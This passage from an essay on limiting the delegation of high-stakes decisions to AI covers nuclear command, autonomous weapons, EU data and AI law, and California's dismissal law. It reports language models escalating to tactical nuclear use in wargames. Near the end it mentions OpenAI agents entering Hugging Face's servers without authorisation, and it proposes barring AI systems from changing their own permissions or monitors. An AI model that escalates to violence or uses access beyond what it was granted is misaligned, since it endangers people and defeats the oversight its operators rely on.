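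In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 86 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. In two other cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the game's rules turned into all-out war to simulate an accident.

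The design of such games affects how often the models use nuclear weapons. Payne's games had winners and losers, and he gave one of the imaginary leaders a taste for risk. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a more extreme game, in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them is always the best move under the rules, so a model that launches may simply be playing well.

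So these studies are poor evidence of what a model would recommend in a real crisis, and they don't measure whether leaders would listen. They are better evidence that testing can't replace a ban. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a ministry that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

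A ban can cover some advice if it is worded as broadly as the promise made by France and Britain. Governments could also require that leaders have a source of information that doesn't depend on the same software, as American officers had during the false alarm of 1979.

### A promise that nobody can inspect

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether a program or a general chose the targets. To find out, inspectors would have to read some of the most secret software a country owns, and the country could replace it after they left. Without a means of checking, a treaty that forbids delegating this choice depends on each side wanting to keep its promise.

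Most leaders probably want to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands, because a president gains little from giving a machine the power to start a war that would destroy his own country. Governments can also build the requirement for human action into the equipment, for example by making two officers turn separate keys. This doesn't prove to a rival that the ban is being kept, but it makes an accidental breach much less likely.

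Leaders have the strongest reason to automate when they fear that a first strike would kill them before they could respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation in the 1980s. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker. The Soviet designers reportedly considered leaving out the crew but decided against it. Payne cites experimental work in which automated nuclear threats seemed more credible because people had less control over them. A state might therefore see an advantage in breaking the ban openly. Keeping missiles on submarines, where they would survive a first strike, reduces this temptation.

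### Weapons that select their own targets

Governments have found it much harder to agree on conventional weapons. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who switches it on may not know what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The general laws of war already apply to these weapons, so an army using them must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

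In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a specific rule. About 100 countries wanted binding limits soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections about procedure also led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week.

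The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference.

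Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, so that no single country could veto it. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Both treaties have many members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might mainly bind the countries least likely to build them.

In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions, though people sometimes mistake it for a ban. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, so nobody has to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use,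 but the department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. It can also rewrite the directive without Congress's approval. Anthropic tried to set a firmer limit by contract, which led to its dispute with the department.

### Speed, and machines that decide better

A military that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. A missile flying at the speed of sound will reach a ship 5 kilometres away in about 15 seconds. If the crew needs 20 seconds to identify the missile and approve a shot, the ship will be hit. No navy would accept a ban that required human approval in such cases.

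According to Human Rights Watch (2024), most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to prohibit those that target people and those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. A gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal under such a treaty. So could a drone that flies itself the last stretch to a vehicle its pilot has picked, depending on how the treaty defines control. But a software update might let the same drone pick its own vehicles, and an inspector couldn't tell from the outside. The pressure to break the treaty is therefore strongest where cheating is easiest, so a treaty alone is unlikely to stop countries from putting their own interests first.

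A ban could also reserve a decision for people when a machine would make it more safely. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner after misreporting what their own computer had correctly recorded. If letting a future weapon decide harmed fewer civilians than letting soldiers decide, a ban would lead to more deaths. Nobody has shown this for any weapon that targets people, and even a weapon that was safer on average could have a fault that made thousands of units fail on the same day. But the objection could become stronger as systems improve. Governments could make a ban expire after, say, ten years unless they renew it, so that they have to review the evidence.

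### A score that counted as a decision

European law deals more directly with the difference between deciding and advising. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

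The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy, because SCHUFA would not count as having made the decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

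The ruling applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, though the court didn't put it that way. The lender had the formal right to decide, but according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. A regulator could test for this by counting how often lenders depart from the score. If they hardly ever do, the score is the decision. By the same reasoning, a threat assessment that a president would almost never question would be part of the decision to launch.

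The test is imperfect, as a bank might follow an accurate score 98 per cent of the time because it has checked the score and agrees with it. The court did not say how much reliance is too much, so banks and scoring companies can still argue over where the limit is. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed, which would make it look less like a ban.

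### Oversight by design

The EU's AI Act bans only a few uses outright, such as predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. For a longer list of "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and safety components of electricity grids, Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

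The Act goes further in one case, when a system identifies a person from biometric data such as an image of their face. At least two competent people must then generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Police and border agencies can be exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under national or EU law.

Companies that break the high-risk rules will face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover once the rules apply. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a change that took effect that July moved the dates to December 2027 for most of the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act also excludes military uses and research and development before a system reaches the market, so it leaves out two of the three high-stakes settings that Stix and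 colleagues identified.

### Dismissals in California

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 2027, no employer in California may "rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the decision, the employer may not use the system's output. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the statute.

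National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. A reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the report to dismiss her. The check works because the reviewer has information that the software didn't use.

The law is narrower than its supporters first wanted. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reported that Newsom had vetoed a version in 2025 that he called "overly broad". That bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (National Law Review, 2026). Successive drafts of the new bill dropped workers' right to sue for damages and the rules on "deactivation",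 according to the summary in *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026). Deactivation is when a platform shuts a driver or courier out of its app, which is how an algorithm would fire many couriers.

California adopted similar rules for other professions. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, and ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) mentions a ban on lawyers handing core work entirely to AI.

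### When a signature means something

A person can sign off on a decision without properly reviewing it, as the earlier evidence on deference suggests. Suppose a firm's software recommends dismissing 100 employees in a year and is wrong about 20 of them. A reviewer who examines other evidence might catch 15 of the mistakes, leaving 5 people wrongly dismissed, while one who glances at the screen and agrees might catch only 1, leaving 19. In either case, the firm would send the dismissed employees the same notice, which must say that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output.

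The civil penalty of $500 per violation gives the firm only a modest reason to choose the careful reviewer. If a proper review takes two hours and costs $80, reviewing all 100 cases costs $8,000. Skipping the reviews could cost $50,000 in penalties, assuming one violation per dismissal, so a firm weighing only these two costs would skip the reviews if it thought the chance of getting caught was below 16 per cent. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which makes skipping the reviews less attractive.

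The law also makes cheating harder in civil cases. Once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A firm without records of its reviews would struggle to do this. But National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the statute never defines "primarily relies", so employers and prosecutors will probably argue about it in court.

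A better rule would test whether reviewers catch errors or simply approve whatever they are given. A regulator could require large employers to mix some deliberately wrong recommendations into the real ones and report how many of the wrong ones their reviewers rejected.

### Where the penalties are

Existing rules on delegation carry penalties mainly where the possible harm is smallest.

| Rule | Decision | What people must do | Penalty | Position in November 2026 |
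|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement | Using nuclear weapons | Keep control | None | Political promise |
| US defence act, section 1638 | Carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | Take positive action | None | Statement of policy |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Running nuclear command systems | Control and oversee | None | Adopted but not binding |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Using force with autonomous weapons | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | Internal discipline | Policy the department can change |
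| Conventional weapons convention | Still under negotiation | Still under negotiation | None yet | Two years of further work |
| EU privacy law, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Intervene if the person asks, in many cases | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | In force, with changes proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk uses | Oversee, and be able to stop the system | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
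| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output | $500 per violation, plus possible damages | Applies from July 2027 |

The reason is mostly practical, since a court can fine an employer but nobody can fine Russia for what its missile software does. The lack of a penalty matters most for autonomous weapons, where breaking the rule could win a battle, and less for nuclear launch, where governments have their own reasons to comply.

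### Bans and graded limits

People can also limit a delegation instead of forbidding it. A company can cap what an agent may spend, have people review only the riskiest decisions, or give a system access for one task and then withdraw it. Such limits fit more jobs than a ban does. If a bank employee had to approve each block on a card payment, criminals would empty accounts while the requests waited. Limiting how many payments the system can block in an hour would be more useful.

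With graded limits, a firm can also let a system do more as its record improves, which avoids keeping a ban after the reasons for it are gone. But somebody has to judge the record, and rare errors take a long time to appear.

Limits are also easier to erode than bans. Suppose the firm whose AI system pays invoices of up to $500 raises the limit by half after every year without a serious mistake. After ten such years, the system can pay almost $29,000 at a time, though no single increase looked reckless. This is the gradual process described in premise 3. Under a ban, the first step is a violation, so a manager who wants to take it has to argue for it openly.

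Bans can erode too, through exceptions and waivers, but each exception leaves a record that others can challenge. California's legislators, for example, removed couriers from the dismissal law in public drafts, whereas people outside a company don't normally see it raise a spending limit.

The two approaches work well together. The treaty model that Human Rights Watch describes combines a ban on some weapons with limits on others, and the AI Act combines banned uses with required oversight. A company could similarly forbid an agent to change its own spending limit but let managers adjust it.

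### Which decisions suit a ban

A rule requiring human approval lets people veto a decision, so it works best when doing nothing is the safer mistake. A reviewer who wrongly blocks a dismissal leaves someone employed for another month, but equipment burns if an engineer wrongly stops a protective relay from disconnecting a faulty line. For the same reason, it makes sense to forbid software from launching a missile but allow it to cancel a launch.

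The decision also has to be easy to recognise and rare enough for people to examine properly. Nuclear launch meets both conditions. Dismissals meet them fairly well, since an employer can usually wait a day and ask the employee for an explanation. Attacks on people are also easy to recognise, but there may be thousands of them in a war, and soldiers may have less than a minute to decide. A ban on delegating these decisions is still worth having, though it will need narrow exceptions and will be harder to enforce. On a power grid, a rule can require human approval for planned switching, but emergency switching needs automatic equipment with tight limits.

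A ban on delegating "running the economy" or "controlling infrastructure" would work poorly, because each consists of millions of small decisions and no one could tell when a company had delegated too many. Dependence grows through many small delegations, so a ban on particular decisions does little to prevent it. The clearing house that dismissed its staff could obey every rule in the table and still be unable to settle trades without its AI system. To prevent this, a rule would have to require trained staff and regular drills.

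None of the rules in the table was written for AI development, where the pressure to delegate is especially strong. A laboratory could start with a narrow prohibition, such as not letting an AI system approve changes to its own permissions or to the software that monitors it. People would need to make such decisions far less often than they review code, and a mistaken refusal would usually only cause a delay. Rival laboratories would still need a way to check each other's compliance.

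Even a perfectly enforced ban on delegating a decision binds only the people who might delegate it. OpenAI had never authorised its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, so a law against authorising it would not have prevented this. Such a ban also needs security strong enough to stop a system from making the decision without authorisation.
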